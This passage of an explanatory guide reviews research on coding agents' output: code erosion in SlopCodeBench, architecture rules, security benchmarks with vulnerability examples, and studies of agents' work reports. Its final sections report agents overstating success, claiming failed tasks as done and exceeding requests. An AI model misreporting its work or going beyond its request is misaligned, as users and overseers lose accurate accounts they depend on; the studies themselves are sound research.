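3. Find code by its structure. The pattern `$X == $X`, for example, finds places where a program compares something with itself.
4. Select code by further rules and repair it automatically.
5. Add Go, Rust and Java.

The shortest solution to the first step is one function that searches only files whose names end in `.py`. The second step involves ten file endings and three languages, and some rules apply to only one language. An agent can add `if` branches to the same function, or it can set up a table that lists each language with its file endings and the code that reads it. Adding Java to the table takes a new entry and a reader for Java, whereas with the branches a programmer has to find and change every place that mentions a language.

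The third step is harder if the program is poorly designed. A regular expression treats a file as a string of characters, but matching the new patterns requires finding where each expression in the code begins and ends. A program built entirely around regular expressions therefore has to be rewritten. In one agent's solution, the function `find_matches_in_file` had grown to 117 lines by the fifth step, with branches for each kind of rule inside one loop.

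Blaming an agent for not foreseeing Java in the first step would be unfair. Preparing for every possible extension takes time and makes a program harder to read, and most of the extensions never happen. The second step is a better place to judge the design, because the agent then knows that the list of languages can grow and can either reorganise the code or add another branch.

### The measures

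Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decline. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. It builds on an older measure, cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly one plus the number of places where a function can take different paths, such as an `if` or a loop. Each function gets a "mass":

```
mass    = complexity × √(lines of code)
erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10
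          ÷ mass of all functions
```

The square root keeps the length of a function from outweighing its complexity. Suppose a program has one function with complexity 15 and 100 lines, and ten functions with complexity 3 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 15 × 10 = 150. Each small one has a mass of 3 × 4 = 12, so all ten have a total mass of 120. Erosion is 150 / 270, or 56%.

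Splitting the large function into two functions of complexity 8 each reduces erosion to zero, because no function's complexity is above 10 any more. The split may improve the code, or the two functions may depend on each other so heavily that a reader has to study them together. Erosion is zero in both cases, so it is more useful for finding functions to read than for grading a program.

Verbosity is the share of lines that are redundant. A line counts as redundant if it matches one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once, or if it duplicates the structure of other lines.

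### How agents' programs changed

SlopCodeBench has 36 problems, divided into a total of 196 steps called checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives the new requirements and the program it has written so far, but not the earlier conversation or any of the tests. The requirements describe only what the program must do, so the agent decides how to organise it. The researchers tested 15 models on Python versions of the problems.

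The best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the checkpoints (29 of 196). No model completed any problem without an error. The standard is strict because tests from earlier checkpoints also count, so one old mistake can spoil every later result. Without those earlier tests, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1%, and it passed 66.8% when only the behaviour stated or shown in the requirements counted. GPT-5.5 is the newest model in the study and stronger ones have appeared since, so these rates probably understate how well current agents would do.

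Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7 over the course of a problem. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line main function that used a standard Python module to read the user's options. Seven checkpoints later, the agent had replaced the module with its own code, in which each option had two nearly identical branches, one for `--role admin` and one for `--role=admin`. The function had grown to 240 lines, and its complexity had risen from 13 to 92. By the formula above, its mass grew from about 80 to about 1,425.

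Newer models did not always write better-structured code. Average erosion fell from 0.73 for GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT-5.5, but rose from 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for Opus 4.7.

It is less clear that erosion made the later work harder. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled between the start and the end of a problem, and the share of checkpoints at which agents passed the core tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. But the programs had also become longer and the requirements more demanding, and the study did not test how agents would have done if they had continued from a well-organised version of the same program.

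SlopCodeBench's own correlations also suggest caution. Erosion had almost no correlation with whether the agent passed the next checkpoint (−0.02) and only a weak one with what that checkpoint cost (0.17). The number of lines predicted both better (−0.21 and 0.50). Cuadron and Gupta's experiment also found that agent code that had passed verification was nearly as good a base for further work as human code. A 240-line function may be a bigger problem for human maintainers, who read more slowly than a model, but SlopCodeBench did not test that.

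### Comparison with human projects

Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 public Python projects, from hobby programs to large frameworks. The latest versions of these projects averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, compared with 0.68 and 0.44 for the agents' programs. Popular projects scored no better than obscure ones.

The difference over time is smaller than it appears from the headline figures. Erosion rose in 53% of the human projects with enough history to measure, compared with 77% of the agents' runs. Verbosity rose in 68% of those projects and 75.5% of the runs. The researchers also report that erosion grew five times as fast per step in the agents' programs. However, a step for an agent was a whole new feature in a young program, while a step for a human project was the interval between two commits (recorded changes) sampled from a history that could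 span decades.

The instructions also put the agents at a disadvantage. In the standard prompt, the researchers told them to write a program that fully met the requirements and added, "That is all you need to do." The researchers then tried two other prompts with three of the models. The "anti-slop" prompt listed habits to avoid, including huge functions, deep nesting and long chains of `if` and `else`. The "plan-first" prompt called for a plan, a simple solution and then a clean-up.

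| Model | Prompt | Checkpoints passed, % | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Standard | 11.2 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Anti-slop | 11.2 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Plan-first | 8.2 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 10.7 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | Anti-slop | 9.2 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plan-first | 9.7 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 14.8 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
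| GPT-5.5 | Anti-slop | 9.2 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.5 | Plan-first | 8.2 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The anti-slop prompt cut GPT-5.5's erosion by more than half, to well below the average of the human projects, and brought its verbosity close to theirs. In most cases, the code still got worse from one checkpoint to the next. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt ended a problem with better code than it started with. The two prompts raised costs by 12.1% on average.

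GPT-5.5 also passed fewer checkpoints with either prompt, 18 instead of 29 with the anti-slop one. The study has only one run per combination, so part of this drop may be chance. The drop is still a reason to rerun all the tests after an agent has tidied its code.

### What happened in established projects

A benchmark in which nobody reviews the code may exaggerate the decline. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) instead compared 74 real, public Java projects that had started using coding agents with 77 similar projects that showed no sign of using them. The study used monthly snapshots of each project from six months before the adoption date to six months after.

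They counted faults in the architecture, meaning how a program is divided into parts and how those parts depend on one another. The most common fault by far was a circular dependency. For example, if the booking code and the invoice code depend on each other, nobody can change, test or replace one without the other.

After adoption, the projects grew 12.8% more than the comparison group, but the number of architectural faults was practically unchanged (+1.1%). The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 11% in that number. Faults per thousand lines fell by 6.7% because the amount of code grew, so a team that tracks such a ratio should also check the total number of faults.

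Six months is a short time for architecture to decay, and the effect on faults per line was still growing at the end of that period. All the projects were mature, so people had designed their architecture before the agents arrived. The analysis program ran out of memory on some of the largest projects, so the study excluded them.

According to Larsen and Moghaddam's summary, an earlier study found less favourable results for the code itself. After 806 projects adopted the AI code editor Cursor, complexity rose by 41% and warnings from automatic code checkers by 30%. The amount of code rose by 28.6%, so complexity per line increased by about 10% and warnings per line hardly increased. The two studies are compatible if agents write more complicated functions but mostly preserve the boundaries between the parts of a program, an explanation that Larsen and Moghaddam suggest but did not test.

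SlopCodeBench fits the same explanation, since it measures what happens inside functions. In the first months, a reviewer of an established project is therefore more likely to encounter oversized functions than a new circular dependency.

### When the request prescribes the structure

A team can also tell the agent how to organise the code. *Constraint Decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) tested how well this works for the server side of a website. The required functions stayed the same across tasks, but the requirements about structure increased. At the lowest level, the agent could organise the program as it liked. Higher levels added requirements for separate layers for different jobs, then a particular database, and then a particular library for accessing it.

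The share of test conditions met by the more capable combinations of model and harness fell by an average of 30 percentage points from the lowest level to the highest. The most robust combination lost 17 points. At the highest level, it met 78.6% of the conditions, but only 8.3% of its runs met all of them. The models included GPT-5-mini and MiniMax-M2.5, which are much less capable than the best current models.

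The agents rarely violated the structural requirements. When the researchers ignored violations and counted only whether the program worked, the average loss was still 28 points. The programs had the prescribed structure but contained more ordinary mistakes.

The database requirement caused most of the decline. Dente and colleagues compared tasks that differed in a single requirement and found that prescribing a PostgreSQL database lowered scores by 19 points, separate layers by 9, and the access library by at most 2. A database is arguably more than a rule about structure, because it gives the agent more to get right, so 9 points is the better estimate of the effect of architecture alone. The web framework also mattered. Three of the models met about 49% of the conditions with Flask, which leaves most things explicit in the code, but only about 25% with Django, which relies on many unstated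 conventions.

Agents also have trouble with rules that depend on one another. In *ANCHOR* (2026), they often carried out two required actions in the wrong order, and they tended to choose the most direct fix over a requirement with higher priority. With one harness, the share of tasks in which they satisfied every constraint fell from 9.4% for the smallest sets of constraints to 2.7% for the largest. An all-or-nothing score falls as the list grows anyway, but the share of individual links between constraints that agents respected also fell, from 54.3% to 44.0%, as these became more numerous.

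A breach of such a rule is easy to miss in a patch. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) gives an invented but realistic example. A web shop's rules require all database access to go through one module, and a user asks an agent to speed up the product catalogue. The agent keeps recent results in memory, but fetches them with a database query written directly into the code that answers web requests, bypassing the module. The page loads faster and all the tests pass. The patch shows one new import and one query. If somebody later changes the tables and updates the module, this query will still be written for the old ones.

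### Architecture documents for agents

Many teams write their rules into the instruction files that agents read at the start of each session. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, compared such files from 3,346 public projects with the projects' code. The files were mostly accurate about where things are. The researchers estimate that 2.2% of the folders and files named in them were wrong, about the same share as in the descriptions that projects write for people.

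The rules about which parts of the code may use which others were much less reliable. The code already broke 33 of the 184 rules (18%) when they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. The rules often described the architecture the team wanted rather than the one it had. An agent that reads "the interface must not use the database code" and then opens five interface files that use it has conflicting evidence about what to write.

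Ghimire and Damian cite an experiment in which an architecture document helped a model keep to the intended design, and conclude that such guidance helps only if it is right. The experiment was about the benefit of having a document, so their claim that the guidance must be right is an inference. The outdated instruction files that led Codex to rewrite working code support that claim more directly.

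The format of the document seems to matter little for a strong model. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked from plain prose, diagrams or formal interface descriptions, and its average scores ranged only from 8.33 to 8.50 in 15 trials. Prose used less than half as many tokens as diagrams with a list of constraints. A page of accurate prose is therefore enough to start with, and a programmer can check each dependency rule in it by searching the code for imports that break the rule.

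### Designs that are too slow

Some design faults make a program slow. Suppose a program must find one member by number among a million records. If it reads the records one after another, it needs about 500,000 comparisons on average. A database can avoid this with an index, a sorted list of values that gives the location of each record. Each comparison halves the part of the list left to search, so 20 are enough, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. In a test with ten members, both versions finish too quickly for anyone to notice the difference.

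A query can also fail to use an existing index. If it converts each member number to text before comparing it, the database generally can't use an index on the original numbers and reads the whole table. The result is correct and the index is visible in the code, but the query runs slower than it should.

Another common fault is a query inside a loop. If the club's export looks up the member's name separately for each booking, and each lookup takes 2 milliseconds, then 200 bookings take 0.4 seconds. A list of 50,000 bookings takes 100 seconds, by which time the request has probably timed out. One query that fetches all the names at once avoids the problem.

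An agent is unlikely to discover such faults by itself, because its tests use little data and check only whether the result is right. Agents can do very well if somebody measures the speed and gives them the results. *The benchmarkpocalypse*, an essay on danluu.com, argues that running a model in a loop has made specialised, fast code many orders of magnitude cheaper to write. Its example is a regular expression program that is slower overall than the established Rust library, but that a user could adapt to be faster for one job.

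### What to inspect

Duplication is the quickest thing to look for. A reviewer can search the project for the main terms in the patch, such as "fee" and "total", to see whether a function for the job already exists. Programs that detect copied code find repeated passages but often miss two different ways of computing the same thing, such as the club's two fee totals. Repetition is not always a fault. The machine learning library Transformers scored 0.45 for verbosity, higher than the average agent, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models. To judge whether repetition matters, a reviewer can ask whether a future change would have to be made in every copy.

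The free tool Radon lists the complexity of every function in a Python program, which helps to identify functions that are growing. The change in complexity after a patch is more informative than the absolute value, and a function that has grown in each of the last few patches is worth reading closely. It also helps to consider how many places in the code would have to change for the next similar request. If adding a third type of club membership would mean changing six places, it takes less work to ask for a reorganisation now, as a separate patch that leaves the program's behaviour and its tests unchanged.

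New dependencies appear in the import lines. A new package needs the checks described earlier. A new import between two parts of the program may create a circular dependency or break a rule of the architecture, as in the web shop. There, bypassing the database module could also skip a permission check that the module performs. A short program can test such rules on every patch, which is more reliable than expecting the agent or the reviewer to remember them.

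Data structures deserve careful review even when they take up only a few lines, because stored data outlives the code that wrote it. The club's `clashes` function works in whole hours. If the database also stores bookings that way, allowing half-hour bookings later would affect every saved record and every function that reads one. Storing full dates and times would have taken no extra work at the start. A reviewer can ask what each new field or table cannot represent, and whether the club is likely to need it.

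Finally, the program should be tested on far more data than the tests contain. An agent can generate 10,000 artificial bookings and then 20,000, and time the same operation on both. If the time roughly doubles, it is growing in proportion to the data. If it quadruples, the program is probably comparing every record with every other, and ten times the data will take a hundred times as long. For a slow query in SQLite, a widely used database, the command `EXPLAIN QUERY PLAN` shows how the database looks for the data. `SCAN` usually means that it reads the whole table or index, and `SEARCH` usually means that it reads only part.

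## Looking for security errors in the design

A well-organised program that passes its tests can still let a stranger read its data. Functional tests check that a program does what somebody wanted, but many security faults are extra things it does, and people rarely test for behaviour they haven't thought of.

### A login check without an ownership check

The tennis club's export function never checks whose bookings it returns. Suppose the agent connects it to the website like this:

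```
@app.get("/export")
@login_required
def export():
    member_id = int(request.args["member"])
    season = int(request.args["season"])
    return export_bookings(member_id, season)
```

The second line blocks anyone who has not logged in. The fourth takes the member's number from the web address, so member 17 downloads a file from `/export?member=17&season=2025`. The agent writes two tests, and both pass. In one, member 17 logs in and receives the right bookings. In the other, a visitor who hasn't logged in gets the login page.

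But if member 17 changes the address to `member=18`, the server returns member 18's bookings. A short script could try every number and collect every member's bookings. The server's log would show only ordinary, successful requests.

The code handles authentication, which establishes who a user is, but not authorisation, which decides what that user may do. The simplest repair is to ignore the number in the address and use the logged-in member's own. But the treasurer needs everyone's bookings for the accounts, and that repair would lock the treasurer out. The correct check therefore depends on a club rule:

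```
    if member_id != current_user.id and not current_user.is_treasurer:
        abort(403)
```

The code 403 means the server refuses the request. In the test, member 17 requests member 18's file and must get a refusal, then the treasurer requests the same file and must receive it.

This check protects only one page. If the invoice page also takes a member number from the address, it needs the same check, and so does every page that an agent adds later. A safer design has one function that takes the logged-in user and the requested member, applies the rule and only then loads the bookings. A reviewer can then search for pages that bypass this function.

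### Scoring the same code for function and security

For *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) had models write the server side of 28 small web applications in each of 14 frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks. They ran functional tests on each program and then attacked it with exploits that security experts had written. One application is a calculator that receives a sum as text. The shortest solution passes the text to the language's `eval` function, which runs it as code. This gives the correct answer, but it also lets a visitor run any code they type in.

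In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 had the highest share of working programs, at 60%, and o3-mini had the highest share that both worked and resisted the attacks, at 35%. About half of the working programs were open to attack. The attacks can miss faults, so the true share of secure programs may be lower.

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark SusVibes from existing Python projects. They removed features that programmers had first written with a vulnerability and later repaired, and had an agent rewrite each one from a description that didn't mention the vulnerability. Tests from the repair, hidden from the agent, checked whether the vulnerability had returned. Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 57% of the 186 tasks, but working and secure code for only 11.8%.

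One of the agent's failures was in Django's password check. If an account has no usable password, the secure version still does a slow calculation so that all login attempts take about the same time. The agent's version correctly rejected the attempt, but it did so immediately, and an attacker could tell from the speed of the response that the account existed.

### Results from 2026

The security company Endor Labs has tested newer agents on an extended version of SusVibes. The table combines results from the company's *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* and *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026).

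| Harness and model | Works, % | Works and is secure, % | Secure share of working patches, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3 | 7.8 | 14 |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9 | 24.0 | 28 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7 | 32.4 | 44 |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1 | 34.1 | 42 |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2 | 37.4 | 43 |

Secure results have become much more common, but more than half of the working patches from the best models still contain the old vulnerability. Fable 5.1 leads Opus 5 because it writes more working code, and the share of that code that is secure is nearly the same for both models. The harness a model runs in also affects its score. Endor Labs found that Claude Fable 5 scored 29% for working and secure code in Cursor, compared with about 19% in Claude Code.

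These scores leave out solutions that an agent copied or recalled from training. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports that counting memorised solutions would raise Fable 5.1 to 41.3% and Opus 5 to 46.4%, reversing their order. Endor Labs sells tools for securing AI-written code, so it benefits from low scores, but researchers without such a product have found a similar gap.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) turns 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages into 450 tasks. Each vulnerability appears in tasks of three sizes, in which the agent fills in a function, writes a whole file or rebuilds a larger part of the project. Six agents completed 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, wrote working and secure code for 25.1% of the tasks and avoided only about 12% of the vulnerabilities at all three sizes.

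In one task, the agents had to rebuild a feature that imports archives of YAML files, a text format for structured data. Kimi-K3's program read the files with the YAML library's default loader, which also creates any program objects a file names. An attacker can use this to make the server run harmful code. Kimi-K3 wrote 33 checks of its own, and its program passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the library's safe loader and passed both sets of tests.

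Success varied greatly with the kind of weakness. Across all six agents, 34.3% of attempts produced working, secure code when the danger was a memory error, such as writing past the end of a list. This fell to 18.3% for access control and 0.7% for tasks that required the program to withhold some information. Careful programmers check the length of a list out of habit, and the code shows how long the list is, but the code may not show that the club keeps members' phone numbers private.

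Neither benchmark shows that agents write less secure code than people. In SusVibes, human programmers had introduced the vulnerability in every task, so their first versions would score zero. Wu and colleagues also favoured difficult cases. BaxBench avoids this selection because its applications don't come from known human mistakes. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, ran the 28 BaxBench applications in one framework with Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. Of the 26 programs that worked, 17 resisted every attack, and the other nine, about a third, were vulnerable to at least one.

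Models do better on flaws with a well-known remedy. Veracode (2026) reported in October that 18 models avoided the tested flaw in 62% of tasks on average, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol did so in 73%. These figures don't measure whether the code works. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) breaks the results down by type of flaw. Models avoided SQL injection, in which a visitor's text becomes part of a database command, in 83.7% of cases. They avoided cross-site scripting, in which a visitor's text runs as code in other people's browsers, in only 18%.

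### What a security reminder changes

Wu and colleagues repeated all 450 tasks with four of the models, but added one sentence to each request to ask for secure code with no plausible vulnerabilities.

| Model | Works, without → with reminder, % | Works and is secure, without → with reminder, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1 → 87.6 | 24.7 → 46.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1 → 87.6 | 21.3 → 38.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3 → 91.8 | 22.0 → 37.6 |
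| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6 → 70.4 | 18.0 → 19.1 |

For three of the four models, the reminder greatly improved security with almost no loss of working code, so it is worth including in every request. Even so, nearly half of GPT-5.6-Sol's working programs remained vulnerable. The SusVibes tests already included a general instruction of this kind, which is one reason not to compare their scores directly with the scores of about 25% here.

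In 2025, security instructions had caused a larger drop in working results. When Zhao and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet first choose the likely weaknesses from a list, the share of its results that both worked and were secure rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, but the share that worked, whether secure or not, fell from 57% to 50%.

Detailed security requirements can still make code fail functional tests. Farinha gave Opus 4.5 security requirements from a manual Farinha had written. The share of working programs that resisted every attack rose from 17 of 26 to 18 of 21. But five fewer programs worked, so the number that both worked and resisted every attack grew by only one. In four of the six tasks that newly failed, the code was stricter than the task required. One program rejected passwords shorter than eight characters, but the test used `pass1`. Many site owners would prefer the stricter version,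 so part of the apparent drop in working programs comes from the tests.

A general reminder can't supply a rule that only the owner knows. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the results for withholding data and for refusing to contact forbidden addresses were still among the lowest even with the reminder. Writing the rule into the request helps more, for example "members may download only their own bookings, and the treasurer may download everyone's".

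Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, had agents build a web application and told them that users should see only their own records. With the framework FastAPI, the agents failed only one or two of the 25 tests of stated requirements, and none of those failures involved access to records. With Next.js, which supplies fewer protections, they passed about three-quarters of the tests, and the restrictions on administrators' pages worked in some runs but not in others. None of the 12 runs limited repeated login attempts, which nobody had requested. This small sample suggests that agents mostly build the protections they are asked for, and that those protections still need testing.

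### Cloudflare's OAuth library

In March 2025, Cloudflare, a company that runs servers and network services for websites, published an early version of a library for OAuth. OAuth lets an application use somebody's account on another site without learning the password. Claude wrote most of the library. According to the library's README file, security experts reviewed every line and compared it with the OAuth standards.

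The engineer Kenton Varda began the project as a sceptic and expected to laugh at the results. He published the prompts with the code, so outsiders can follow the work. duncan.dev's *Cloudflare's OAuth provider written by Claude* notes that almost every feature needed correction and refinement. Experts therefore caught many faults before release, and Claude repaired most of them when told to.

The experts missed a serious one. Suppose the tennis club's website used such a library, and a calendar application wanted to read a member's bookings:

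1. The application sends the member to the club's site, with a return address called `redirect_uri`.
2. The member logs in and approves the request.
3. The club's site sends the member's browser to the return address, together with a secret code.
4. The application exchanges the code for access to the bookings.

Before step 3, the site must check that the return address is one the application has registered. Otherwise, an attacker could send members a link containing the attacker's own return address and receive the secret code. *Reviewing Cloudflare's AI coded Workers OAuth Provider*, an outside review, describes how the library failed to make this check properly. The library still worked for honest applications because they give a registered address. Cloudflare has since fixed the flaw.

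According to the security advisory for the flaw, the library's author knew about this requirement, thought about it at length and then forgot to make sure the check was in the code. A reviewer reading line by line can easily overlook a missing check, because no line is faulty. Listing the required checks and writing a test to break each one would have been more likely to expose the omission.

Ory's *Cloudflare, please don't vibe code your own crypto* presents the library as a warning against AI-written security code. But Ory sells login software, and we can't tell from one flaw whether people working without Claude would have done better. Claude made the same kind of omission in a small login program published by Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI tools. The program did not check OAuth's `state` value, which ties the end of a login to its beginning, and somebody else pointed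 out that attackers could exploit this.

### People who program with an assistant

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues had people solve security-related programming tasks with or without an AI assistant (*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, 2022). Those with an assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

Later studies agree only in part. Sandoval and colleagues (2023) had 58 students write a small program in C, and those with an assistant produced serious security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without one. *Artificial-Intelligence Generated Code Considered Harmful* (2024) agrees with Perry and colleagues, but it compared code written by models with code written by people, so it did not test what people do with an assistant. The 2026 benchmarks confirm that assistants still write insecure code, but they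 have no human participants, so they can't show whether today's users trust that code too much.

### Whether skill at finding flaws carries over

Current models are also good at finding vulnerabilities, as the improved reports to curl showed. This might suggest that they can keep vulnerabilities out of their own code.

The results for Claude Opus 4.8 suggest that skill at finding security flaws carries over only partly to writing secure code. According to Appen's *Security Benchmark*, the model found 62.4% of 141 confirmed vulnerabilities, the best result among 21 models. Yet on Endor Labs' tasks it wrote working and secure code in at most 20.7% of cases. The two tests use different programs and measures, so the gap between the percentages means little by itself. But unlike a model that searches for flaws, one that writes a booking export has no finished program to inspect and no explicit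 instruction to look for security errors.

The effect of the security reminder is better evidence, because the same models did the same tasks with and without it. GPT-5.6-Sol nearly doubled its score with this one added sentence, so it already had knowledge that it had not applied, but it still failed more than half of the tasks.

Models can also apply this knowledge without being told about a particular flaw. Compagna describes a task in Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices. The original programmers had published its error log in a way that bypassed the login check, so anyone on the network could read it. Fable 5.1 read the login code before it wrote anything, recognised the bypass and made the log require a login. No other agent Endor Labs had tested solved this task securely.

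Searching the finished code should help, but the search has to find every serious flaw, because an attacker needs only one. If a program has three serious flaws and a model has a 62.4% chance of finding each, independently of the others, it has about a 24% chance of finding all three. False alarms also take time to rule out. In NYU's *Claude Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos says that AI tools did better than expected at finding flaws, but calls many AI-written reports junk.

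### Rules to write down and test

The weaknesses that agents handled worst in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues mostly depend on four questions that only the software's owner can answer. For the club, they might lead to these tests:

| Question | Possible fault in the club's program | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Who may do this? | A member downloads another member's bookings | Log in as member 17 and request member 18's file |
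| Which data must stay private? | The export includes every column that `load_bookings` returns, even private ones added later | Compare the columns in the file with an approved list |
| Which inputs are unsafe? | A spreadsheet program treats a booking note that begins with `=` as a formula | Save the note `=1+1`, export it and open the file |
| Which addresses may the server contact? | A member enters an internal address for a profile picture, and the server fetches private data from it | Enter an internal address and expect a refusal |

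The owner should write the answers before reading the agent's code, because the code may make an accidental permission look intended. Each forbidden action then needs a test that attempts it.

Automatic security scanners are a useful addition, but they mainly recognise known patterns of dangerous code and have no information about the club's rules. Ong and Vikati ran several scanners on the code from all 12 runs, and none reported a problem. Yet in two of the three runs in which Claude Code used Next.js, the finished application accepted `.exe` program files, although the request had allowed only `.csv` and `.json`. Uploading one such file was enough to expose the fault.

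## Reading the agent's report and its stated confidence

When a coding agent finishes a job, it reports what it changed, ran and found. This report is often all that the user reads. Some users start a long task, leave, and come back to the report, and many only skim the code. An agent that continues the work later may also have little other information about what was done. Yet a basic agent loop does not check the report against the record of commands and their output.

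*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a user whose program kept stopping because database tables were missing. The agent added calls to a setup routine that was supposed to create the tables, and wrote that this "ensures tables exist". The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent examined the routine only after the user complained. The routine discarded every piece of the setup file that began with a comment, and every piece did, so it never created a table.

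The agent had made the change it described but had not checked the effect. Listing the tables would have exposed the mistake within seconds.

### What users object to

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 public projects, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. They had a language model find episodes in which the user corrected the agent or objected to its work, then used a second pass to remove those the conversation didn't support. This left 16,118 episodes. Human reviewers checked 200 of them and judged 93% genuine.

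The table shows the seven classes of failure. An episode can belong to more than one.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes, % |
|---|---|
| Broke a rule the user had stated | 38.3 |
| Misread what the user wanted | 27.0 |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6 |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8 |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.6 |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2 |
| Ran faulty commands | 2.9 |

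Misreporting therefore accounts for more than a fifth of the episodes. This figure doesn't measure how often reports are false, because the data include a false report only if the user noticed it and objected.

Over time, users objected less often per message, but a growing share of their objections were about misreporting. This increase in share was not statistically significant within code editor sessions or command-line sessions alone. Misreporting was more common in command-line episodes (26.7%) than in editor episodes (20.4%), and most command-line sessions came late in the period, which may explain part of the increase.

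When agents went beyond the request, they often treated a question as permission to change the code, or added infrastructure to a small task. If a user asks why the tennis club's invoices are slow, the agent may rewrite the invoice page. Such changes are easy to miss if the user reads only the report.

The agent corrected itself without prompting in only 3% of the few episodes with a visible resolution. This is weak evidence of how often agents correct themselves in general, because the researchers selected episodes in which a user had objected.

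### Four kinds of false claim

Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 of these records of misreporting. They kept cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the claim was wrong or unsupported, which left 395 claims from 297 cases. They compared each claim with the record of the work and could classify 339 of them. Some claims fell into two categories.

| Category | Share of claims, % | Example |
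|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3 | The agent raised a default limit from 100 to 20,000 search results, but the search page still requested 100 |
| Misreported observation | 13.3 | The agent reported 14 items on a to-do list that had 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4 | The agent blamed one function for a silent audio player without isolating the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3 | The agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy", but the health check had tested an older version |

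When agents overstated their success, they had usually done real work. In one case, the agent merged two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the result to the wrong repository, which the tests did not check, so the pull request the user wanted to update had not changed.

In 110 of the claims, some required part was unfinished. In 71, the program failed under a condition that the agent had said it would handle. In another 56, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof of the final one. For example, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for its host program, and the plugin started in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung in the real program.

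These percentages describe false claims that users noticed and agents admitted. Wrong explanations may be more common than the table suggests, since users can spot a broken page more easily than a wrong explanation for it.

Dealing with a false claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. Half the cases needed no more than three turns and about six minutes. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions, though the broken software probably caused some of that dissatisfaction.

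To estimate how common false claims are, Yang and colleagues examined one report from each session in a separate random sample. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained more than one. A reader who finds one false claim should therefore check the others.

"Unfaithful" includes claims that go beyond the evidence, so some may have been true. The researchers also could not settle every claim and may have missed some unfaithful ones. All the sessions came from public projects whose developers had chosen to share their logs, so the rate may differ inside companies.

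The researchers also built FaithDetector, a program that uses GPT-6 Astra to check each claim against the record of the work for the four kinds of error in the table. They compared it with the same model given only a short request to find unfaithful claims.

| Method | Unfaithful claims found, % | Alarms that were right, % | Macro-F1, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 87.0 | 90.9 | 93.1 |
| Short request | 59.7 | 78.8 | 80.4 |

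An F1 score combines the first two measures into one number. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims.

One agent reported that a list had "infinite scroll", although the user had to press a button to load more entries. FaithDetector caught this error, which the short request missed. But it raised a false alarm about a file that `npm install` normally creates, because the agent had not confirmed that the file existed. Yang and colleagues warn that the detector and their own annotations may share errors, which would make the scores look too high.

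### Failures reported as successes

An agent that fails can still report the failure honestly. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents claim success instead. Most of the data came from simulated customer service, where an agent might tell a traveller it has paid a refund when the database has no record of one.

The eight model families in that test failed in 1,730 of 9,876 runs. Across all the tasks, the share of failures that ended with a claim of success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It was 45% in the airline tasks and 48% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Independent checking may discourage false claims, but only the telecom tasks included it, and they also differed from the others in other ways.

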